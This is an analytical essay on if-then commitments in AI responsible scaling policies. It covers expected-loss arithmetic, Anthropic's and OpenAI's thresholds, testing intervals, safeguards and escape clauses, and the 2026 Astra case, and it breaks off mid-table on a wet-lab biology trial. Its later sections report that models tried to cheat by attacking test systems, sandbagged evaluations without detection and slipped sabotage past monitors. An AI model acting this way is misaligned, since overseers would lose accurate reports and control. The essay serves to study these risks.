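A simple calculation shows when a conditional rule is better than either extreme. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose a company is about to build a new model, and *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous. Going ahead with a dangerous model leads to a catastrophe, with a loss of 100 units. Halting leads to a loss of 20 units, whether or not the model is dangerous. Tests flag a dangerous model with probability *d* and wrongly flag a safe one with probability *f*. When the tests flag a model, the company follows its rule and halts with probability *c*.

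Always proceeding has an expected loss of 100*p*, and always halting has a loss of 20. Under the conditional rule, a dangerous model leads to a halt only if the tests catch it and the company obeys, which happens with probability *cd*. The halt then replaces a loss of 100 with a loss of 20, saving 80. A safe model costs nothing unless there is a false alarm and the company obeys it. The expected loss is therefore

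*p*(100 − 80*cd*) + 20(1 − *p*)*cf*.

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and the company always follows the rule. The expected loss is then 10 for proceeding, 20 for halting, and 4.6 for the conditional rule. The table shows how the range of *p* in which the rule is best changes with the assumptions.

| Cost of catastrophe | Detection, *d* | False alarms, *f* | Compliance, *c* | Rule is best when *p* is about |
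|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3% to 69% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 5% to 31% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3% to 30% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 12% to 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2% to 16% |

If the estimated risk is below each range, the company does better to proceed without the rule, and if it is above, the company should halt without waiting for a test. The ranges illustrate METR's point that good tests make the rule attractive to people with very different estimates of the risk. Poor detection narrows the range, mostly by lowering its upper end, because the expected harm from missing a danger grows as the danger becomes more likely.

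Disobedience also lowers the upper limit, partly because the calculation assumes that everyone obeys an unconditional halt. If companies ignored the halt half the time too, the upper limit would return to 69%. Weak compliance is therefore a reason to prefer an immediate halt only if governments or companies could enforce the halt better than the conditional rule.

In the last row, catastrophe is ten times worse and the loss from a halt is unchanged. The rule is now better than proceeding at a risk as low as 0.2%, but a halt is better than the rule once the risk passes about 16%. Two people who agree about the quality of the tests and the chance of danger could still disagree about the rule because one of them thinks human extinction is far worse than any loss from delay.

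The largest omission is that a halt by one company may not remove the danger. If there is an even chance that a rival builds an equally dangerous model and causes the same catastrophe, halting on a dangerous model has an expected loss of 20 plus 50, so it reduces the expected loss by 30 instead of 80. If the rival's chance is 80%, halting doesn't reduce it at all. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky maintained that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the program and that a careful company should not slow down alone. Readers could easily have thought otherwise. One participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* noted that the Carnegie definition promised delay "if needed", and found it odd to read this as delay only if others delayed too.

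The calculation also assumes that the quality of the tests does not depend on what happens after an alarm. In practice, a company has a reason not to report an alarm if doing so would trigger heavy restrictions. GovAI listed this among Anthropic's justifications for changing its policy, since declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced very costly protections or a pause. Stricter consequences can therefore lower *d*, even if the test has not changed.

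Finally, the example covers one model, while companies keep building new ones. If each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and tests catch 90% of dangerous models, each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Across 20 such models, if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Tests might improve, but models might also get better at defeating them.

### Whether a tenfold cut is plausible

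In the example, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *p*(1 − *cd*). A tenfold cut requires *cd* to be at least 0.9, so even with perfect compliance, tests would have to catch at least nine in ten dangerous models. Christiano used the same figure when readers challenged him, saying that standards had to label more than 90% of unsafe systems "unsafe" but did not have to classify every system reliably. If detection and compliance were both 90%, the reduction would be only about fivefold.

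One commenter found the tenfold claim "wild" for a different reason. The commenter thought the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that the difficulty is unlikely to fall in the narrow range where a few more years of work would matter. A halt would be unnecessary if alignment is easy, and a few years would not be enough to solve the problem if it is extremely hard. The commenter first guessed that strong regulation would divide the risk by about 1.15, then raised the figure to about 1.25 after considering how much national policies had achieved in other fields.

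Christiano replied that a very good rule would produce a longer halt if the problem proved harder. He also thought the range of possible effort was much wider than his critic assumed. If safety concerns had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years, people might put a thousand times as much effort into the problem as a low-effort approach would involve. AI systems used under extreme precautions might add to that effort. If alignment was still unsolved, he thought there was perhaps an even chance that the world could hold off for many years, until other technologies or institutions had changed the situation.

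The commenter doubted that even a thousandfold increase in effort would remove much of the risk, first estimating the reduction at no more than 5% and later at perhaps 20%. Neither side had a worked-out probability distribution for the difficulty of alignment, and both were relying on intuition. Christiano had said elsewhere that mostly nobody knows how difficult alignment is.

Their argument also showed how demanding Christiano's standard of "very good" was. He was imagining international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part, rather than company promises. He thought this would need much less political will than an immediate global moratorium. But it would still need a great deal, and he worried more about whether people would adopt and carry out good rules than about whether danger would go undetected.

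Even a tenfold cut would leave substantial risk. Christiano conceded that a private company imposing a 1% chance of extinction could hardly call itself responsible, and that a more pessimistic person might expect a chance above 10% to remain under very good policies. He also did not think that scaling policies could address the other ways of ruining the future that he had included in his 46% estimate, such as creating a permanent dystopia. The tenfold claim is best read as an estimate of what a demanding international system might achieve, and it offers little information about the effect of the policies companies had published.

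### The objection from risk management

Siméon Campos, who was working on European and international AI standards, argued in October 2023 that scaling policies ignored what other dangerous industries had learned. Under ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates their likelihood and severity, and reduces the total risk below that limit. Campos compared METR's outline with ISO 31000, an international standard for this process, and found the outline weaker at almost every stage.

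Campos mainly objected that the policies set thresholds for abilities but not for risk. A policy might require stronger protections once a model could help most people with a life-sciences degree make a biological weapon. He asked why "most" was the right threshold, and whether it would be acceptable for a tenth of them to succeed. Outsiders could judge whether a limit was reasonable if it were stated as a probability, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. US nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years.

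Campos also objected that the policies had no procedure for finding unforeseen risks, including dangerous combinations of abilities. He criticized METR's suggestion that a careful developer might continue past its limits if less careful rivals were doing so, arguing that every company sees itself as careful. In an informal poll, some forecasters and safety researchers he knew put the annual chance of extinction from a system at Anthropic's next safety level at several percent, and in some cases as high as 5%. Anthropic had published no figure of its own for comparison.

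One supporter of scaling policies answered that everyone already agreed the policies were not enough. The supporter thought the important question was whether adopting them made stronger regulation easier or harder to pass, and said each modest success would make the next more likely. Campos thought there was too little time for gradual improvement, and expected companies to promote weak policies that officials could not tell apart from strong ones.

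Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* for releasing imperfect risk-management methods early and improving them through use. The history of nuclear safety gives this some support. Campos himself observed that the nuclear industry lacked good data on rare accidents in the 1970s and learned to estimate their likelihood by repeatedly trying. AI companies could likewise begin with rough tests. But measuring what a model can do does not necessarily teach a company to estimate risk, and the early policies required companies only to measure abilities.

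A proposal from Bengio and colleagues comes closer to meeting Campos's objection. Developers would prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system will stay within acceptable limits, as aviation and medical-device companies already do. Governments would set the limits and employ experts to check the argument. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so failing to find danger would no longer be enough. This burden would be lighter for weak models, since it is easier to show that a system is safe when it cannot do much.

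This change would make the program less of a compromise. Under METR's rule, a sceptic could expect development to continue until someone found a problem, whereas a strict safety case could stop development because nobody could prove there was no problem. Christiano thought governments would accept the stricter requirement only after someone persuaded them that the unknown dangers worrying safety researchers were serious.

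### The objection from low risk

People who think the danger is small object that conditional rules burden a useful technology on the basis of speculation, since companies must hire testers, build protections and perhaps delay products to prevent harms that have never happened. Karnofsky included a version of this concern in the Carnegie Endowment primer, noting that some people think the effects of innovation are so hard to predict that weighing its harms and benefits in advance will never be useful.

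The rule causes some loss even if the danger never appears, though the usual reply to sceptics is that this loss is small. In the worked example, a model that is certainly safe has an expected loss of 2 under the rule, all from false alarms, compared with zero from proceeding. The expected loss under the rule rises to 10 if the tests wrongly flag half of all safe models. The sceptics are right if the risk is low enough or false alarms are common enough. METR accepted that nobody could promise tests that would catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

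Anthropic's experience supports part of this objection. In May 2025 the company strengthened its protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable work, including a large randomised trial. The new filters had sometimes blocked legitimate customers and had taken up many teams' time. He was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

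However, the company had responded to its uncertainty by adding safeguards, not by halting development. A false alarm that leads to extra filters does much less harm than one that halts development, so the figure of 20 in the example would be far too high for a case like this. The sceptic's argument is stronger against rules that require a long halt on weak evidence or forbid a developer to publish a model's weights. Karnofsky noted that a danger might justify better security for a company's private models but not giving up the large public benefits of open ones.

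The charge of speculation also fits some risks better than others. AI help with biological weapons remained a forecast, supported mainly by tests and expert judgement. Hacking was no longer only a forecast by the summer of 2026, when AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other companies' computers.

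## The parts of an if-then commitment

A company putting an if-then commitment into practice has to decide which catastrophes it wants to prevent, which abilities would make them likely, how to test for those abilities, what safeguards to require, and who may overrule or rewrite the rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient, but they differed in how much they left to their own later judgement.

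### The threat model

A threat model describes how AI could lead to a particular catastrophe, including who would cause it, what stops them now, and what the AI would add. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy covered only disasters (on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic planned for misuse and for models that could act and spread on their own.

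The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses almost the same scale. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting threat is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A rule that depends on tests can cover only dangers that people can measure, so it leaves out some dangers just because they are hard to measure. OpenAI's separate group of abilities for further research includes acting alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests and sabotaging safeguards. These abilities are among those that matter most for misalignment, but they have no thresholds of their own. They can increase the safeguards a model needs once it has passed a threshold in one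 of the three areas OpenAI tracks.

### The capability threshold

By late 2024, companies had published several sets of thresholds but explained little about how they had chosen them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed criteria for choosing tripwires, its term for abilities that should trigger strong and possibly expensive safeguards.

Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to have a plausible threat model and to describe an ability that might appear relatively soon. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation, since a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems at all likely. The ability should also carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He meant the damage that would remain after people reacted. AI that is good at fraud might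 not qualify, because early incidents could lead banks to improve their defences before losses became enormous. The description of the ability should be clear enough to guide the design of a test.

His six candidates were the ability to:

- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- help a state program with moderate resources deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
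- make professional persuasion far more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- greatly improve such a state's hacking operations
- greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it

Four months later OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, arguing that the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The companies agreed more closely about biological weapons, but their wording still differed.

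| Policy | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Anyone, but probably attackers without state backing first | Substantially increases the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | Search engines and textbooks |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | A non-expert | Significantly enables them to develop known biological threats | Other means |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A novice with a basic technical background | Gives meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |

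Karnofsky thought this kind of wording was too vague, because two careful testers could disagree about whether a model's help was "meaningful" or "significant". He suggested that each threshold should come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a disaster in the real world, but testers would have no practical way left to find out, so the company should probably act as if it could. Tests that are easier to run would be useful if failing them was good evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval.

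The comparison in the last column also affects whether a model crosses the threshold. If a company compared each new model with rival models already on sale, each new one might add only a little risk and none would cross the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by using 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the comparison for the same reason, though it allowed itself to lower a model's classification if society's defences improved.

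### Safety levels

Anthropic arranged its thresholds into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program would be ASL-1, which needs no precautions. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model in 2023, was ASL-2 because it showed only early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

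Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It guessed early on that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, or might be able to survive in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it.

OpenAI defines two capability levels: "High", which makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical", which opens a new kind of route. In AI research, a High model would add as much to OpenAI's 2024 research capacity as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model might produce a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

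### The evaluation

A threshold describes something that could happen in the world, and an evaluation uses a smaller task as a proxy for it. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to start with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and run more demanding ones only if a model did well. It would count a model as ASL-3 if extra work costing less than 1% of the original training could bring out the dangerous ability. Someone who stole the weights could probably remove the model's safety training within that budget, so a model's refusal to help would not keep it below the threshold.

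OpenAI also starts with automated tests, and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Even after a high score, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence before deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. This lets the company correct for a bad test, but it also means that an outsider who knows the score may not know whether the safeguards are now compulsory.

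### The safety margin and its timing

A model can improve between tests, so Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger a warning before the model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold margin between the warning and the dangerous level, measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as additional computation. It promised to test the model after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

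The margin has to cover the worst case, in which a model falls just short of triggering the alarm at one test. By the next test, its effective compute is four times as high, and the danger begins at six times the level at the first test. If training continues during the second test, the company has to finish testing before effective compute grows by another factor of 1.5 (6/4).

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a *k*-fold increase takes 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months.

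| Annual growth in effective compute | Time to the next test (4×) | Time to use up the margin (6×) | Time left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 20× | 5.6 months | 7.2 months | 1.6 months |
| 30× | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 100× | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |

At tenfold annual growth, the rule requires a test about every seven months. If growth doubles to twentyfold a year, the same sixfold margin lasts about two months less. A two-month evaluation that would just fit the original schedule would then finish too late. If "doubling" means that a tenfold increase takes six months instead of a year, annual growth is a hundredfold and every period in the table halves.

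Tenfold growth is a fairly low assumption, since recent gains in training compute and efficiency multiply to between ten and thirty times a year.

Anthropic also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. These tests come due before the ones required at each fourfold increase in effective compute, unless effective compute grows more than 256-fold a year. The compute rule therefore matters mainly within a single large training run, where effective compute grows much faster than the yearly average.

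Suppose a 12-week training run uses a constant number of chips and ends with six times the compute of the last model tested. It matches that model's compute after two weeks, reaches four times that amount after eight, and uses up the margin after twelve. The testers have the last four weeks to work, or two weeks if the company doubles the number of chips.

This assumes that a sixfold increase cannot turn a model that barely triggers the alarm into a dangerous one. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* questioned whether even the fourfold interval was safe. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. Something else might change the risk over a threefold increase or less.

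The assessment preferred OpenAI's original plan from 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described that plan as calling for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, which would be every 3.6 months if effective compute grew tenfold a year. OpenAI's 2025 version has no fixed compute interval. The company tests models before deployment, and if it forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it also picks an earlier point for tests.

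### The required safeguards

Anthropic divided its safeguards according to whether the danger came from possessing a model or from using it. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would secure the weights so that most criminals and terrorists couldn't steal them and even a state would find it expensive to do so. Before anyone used the model, experts would have to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously useful help from it, and fail. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

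OpenAI asks its staff to identify the ways a severe harm could happen and show that safeguards address each one. For misuse, they might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, they might argue that the model cannot act on its own, that it behaves well in unfamiliar situations, or that it lacks the access it would need to do harm. They put the evidence in a Safeguards Report, separate from the Capabilities Report on what the model can do. OpenAI noted that this arrangement parallels Anthropic's updated policy.

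Anthropic's test for misuse is fairly concrete, since outsiders can understand what it would mean for the experts to succeed. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't give a probability. OpenAI's requirement is therefore open to Campos's objection that the companies set limits on abilities but not on risk.

### When the safeguards are missing

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy has unusually detailed instructions for an alarm. If the containment safeguards for the next level already exist, Anthropic activates them and continues training. If they do not, it pauses and investigates. What happens next depends on what it finds:

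- If the test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level, Anthropic writes a better test, amends its policy and resumes.
- If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment safeguards in place.
- If the model is already past the next level, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights, and senior staff consider whether to delete them.
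- If customers are already using a model that proves more capable than Anthropic thought, it accepts no new customers for that model and checks whether existing uses are an emergency.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The provision for replacing an overcautious test is sensible, since Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early. But it also lets a company under pressure replace a test its model has just failed, so the strength of the commitment depends on the process for deciding that a result was a false alarm.

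### The escape clause

An escape clause lets a company relax its rule when following it might not make the world safer. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" in which AI could help with the defence, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, publish its reasons.

OpenAI's clause applies in more ordinary conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

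The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it requires safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful company. Suppose three companies have this clause and a fourth releases a dangerous model with almost no protection. Each of the three could argue that its model would add little to a risk that already exists, and all three could end up with weak safeguards.

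### Who decides and who may amend

Under version 1.0, Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. A Responsible Scaling Officer reported to both every quarter, including on any failures to carry out the policy.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to deploy a model, but the chief executive or someone they designate makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process.

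In both companies, the people who are allowed to relax the rule work for or oversee the business that would lose money by following it. Board review makes a hasty change harder, but it does not stop a determined company. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026 by issuing a new version of its policy.

### How the rule differs from other limits

Other proposed limits use a different trigger or have a different effect. An unconditional pause stops development regardless of test results. A fixed compute cap forbids training that uses more than a set amount of computation. A reporting duty triggered by compute requires developers to provide information but allows them to continue. Under a licensing system, developers need a government's permission to proceed.

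The safety cases that Bengio and colleagues proposed put the burden of proof on the developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each safety case to the setting where people will use the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about whether to develop a system.

Two hypothetical models show the differences. Model A takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and good tests find no dangerous abilities. Model B takes only 5 × 10²⁵, but it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and its developer has no adequate safeguards.

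| Limit | Model A: large, no danger found | Model B: smaller, dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | Continues | Stops until safeguards are ready |
| Unconditional pause on frontier models | Stops | Stops |
| Compute cap of 10²⁶ operations | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Reporting duty above 10²⁶ operations | Developer reports and continues | No duty |
| Licence | Needs permission | Needs permission |
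| Safety case | Developer must show that it is safe | Stops unless the developer can show that it is safe |

The if-then commitment gives the best result here because the example assumes good tests. If the tests had missed a danger in Model A, only the unconditional pause and the compute cap would certainly have stopped the model. Compute is a crude guide to danger, but it is easier to measure than ability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts.

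Governments and companies can combine these limits. For instance, a licence could require an if-then commitment, and a company could use a safety case to show that its safeguards are good enough. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers. It requires large ones to publish the methods they use to manage catastrophic risk, but largely lets them choose what to promise. OpenAI publishes its methods in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

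### Hard case: a model used only inside the company

If a company never releases a model that passes a threshold, outsiders cannot misuse the model unless they steal it. But it may still be writing the company's software and helping to train its successor.

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, most ASL-3 safeguards for using a model also apply to Anthropic's own staff. The company would keep records of internal use for at least 30 days and monitor them for harmful requests and for attempts by the model to act in the outside world.

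The safeguards OpenAI requires, and when it requires them, depend on the threshold a model reaches. A model with High biological capability needs secure weights, but OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. A model with High hacking ability also needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For a model that greatly speeds up AI research, OpenAI requires only security controls at the High level, even though such a model would do its most important work inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release.

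OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026. It reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

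OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had missed some of the training and other runs in which models used tools. Its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored. By Astra's release in September, models also had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

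The episode shows why a test just before release can come too late: employees may already have used the model for weeks, and training and testing can themselves be dangerous. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### Hard case: a safeguard nobody knows how to build

Read strictly, an if-then commitment requires a company that cannot build a required safeguard to stop until someone invents it. Anthropic accepted this in 2023, writing that higher levels might need "research or technical breakthroughs" because it was generally impossible at the time to obtain positive evidence that a model was safe. Karnofsky likewise thought it unclear when anyone would be able to reliably detect or control a power-seeking model.

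OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified them. The halt therefore ends when OpenAI writes a standard and decides that its safeguards meet it.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Astra might have reached that level, and on 18 August it still described the update as future work. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and it resumed its large training run on 28 August under new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

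Test results supported that judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult or impossible tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitoring and limited who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The company acknowledged that this restriction would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

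OpenAI also disclosed less reassuring results at the release. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. Astra seems to have been much safer than Sol, but the framework had no Critical standard that outsiders could use to judge whether Astra was safe enough.

A company can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what a safeguard must achieve, as Anthropic did with its expert tests for ASL-3. This is harder when nobody knows what good evidence would look like. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational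 north star", because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

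## Can tests show a dangerous capability in time?

Conditional rules assume that models pass through a weaker, measurable stage before they gain an ability that could cause a catastrophe. For the rules to work, tests must detect that stage while there is still time to respond.

Let *L* be the time between the weaker stage and the dangerous ability, *T* the time testers need to get an answer, and *S* the time needed to build safeguards. A developer that keeps scaling throughout has safeguards in time only if *T* + *S* < *L*. If *L* is nine months, a one-month test followed by six months of building leaves two months to spare. If the test takes eight months, the safeguards must be almost ready when the result arrives. A developer that halts after a positive test needs only *T* < *L*, because it can build the safeguards while development is stopped.

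### Reasons to expect a warning

AI abilities often improve along a visible trend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Anyone following these results would have expected strong hacking models soon, though not in a particular month.

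Developers can also set a threshold well below the point of danger. One supporter of testing for autonomous replication chose that ability because it was probably easier for a model than almost anything catastrophic.

Christiano thought it well over 90% likely that Anthropic's first ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, but this was a judgement rather than a calculation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he also called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". Serious but recoverable harm might still come before the trigger. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), Karnofsky gave a reason for less confidence: AI no longer had stable, well-understood limitations, and new risks could emerge quickly.

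### How capability tests go wrong

A test shows only the minimum a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore concluded in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safeguards must be stronger than the demonstrated ability requires, but nobody can be certain how much stronger. To assess the risk of misuse, testers also have to be better than attackers at finding harmful ways to use the model.

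Attackers may try more often than testers. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 300 has a 95% chance of at least one. Anthropic's first policy partly allowed for this. Someone who helped draft its testing method said that a model needed to succeed only 10% of the time to pass a task, and that testers should spend about $1,000 on computing for each task. Even a large budget may be too small. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

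A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. AISI built a simulated attack called Cooling Tower to test whether models could disrupt industrial equipment. In AISI's April report, Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part. By June, AISI had reported that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

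A test is saturated when many models score close to the maximum, and it can then no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. The highest achievable score may be well below 100%. Epoch AI estimated that only about 65% of the software flaws in ExploitGym, a hacking test, would let an attacker run any code they liked, which the test requires. A model scoring 60% would therefore have little room to improve.

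Testing an early version of a model leaves more time to respond, but further training may make the finished model much stronger. Some outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and people who compared the two reasonably concluded that little had changed. The version released to partners in April was far better at hacking than the early one.

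Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that if-then commitments gave them. These evaluations can be wrong about what a model can do when it tries. Tests can also give wrong results if a model recognises them and behaves differently, which matters most when testing for misalignment.

### Biology and the activation of ASL-3

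In biology, quick tests stopped being reassuring in 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account published by METR (2026). When models still did worse than experts, their scores helped to rule out danger, but high scores do not establish it, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. Karnofsky had predicted in December 2024 that easy tests would eventually provide neither reassurance nor clear signs of danger.

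Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model crossed a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, or if the company could not yet show the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, so it activated them as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

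The new safeguards were narrow. Automatic filters checked requests and answers for extended help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but were not meant to block single facts that anyone could look up. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft.

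Anthropic could act before it had an answer because it had prepared. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the safeguards in place when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, because it expected that a later model might. In the terms used above, *S* was close to zero and the company did not wait for *T*. This is a success for the conditional rule, although the tests had not found a dangerous ability and had only stopped ruling one out.

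By February 2026, Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests provided no strong argument that the risk was low or that it was high. The company had helped support a much more realistic test, a trial in a working laboratory.

### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

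For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on safe tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no guidance, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Five people without AI did so, and four with it. The researchers had planned for much higher numbers, and the people they asked to forecast the result had also expected them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

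| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
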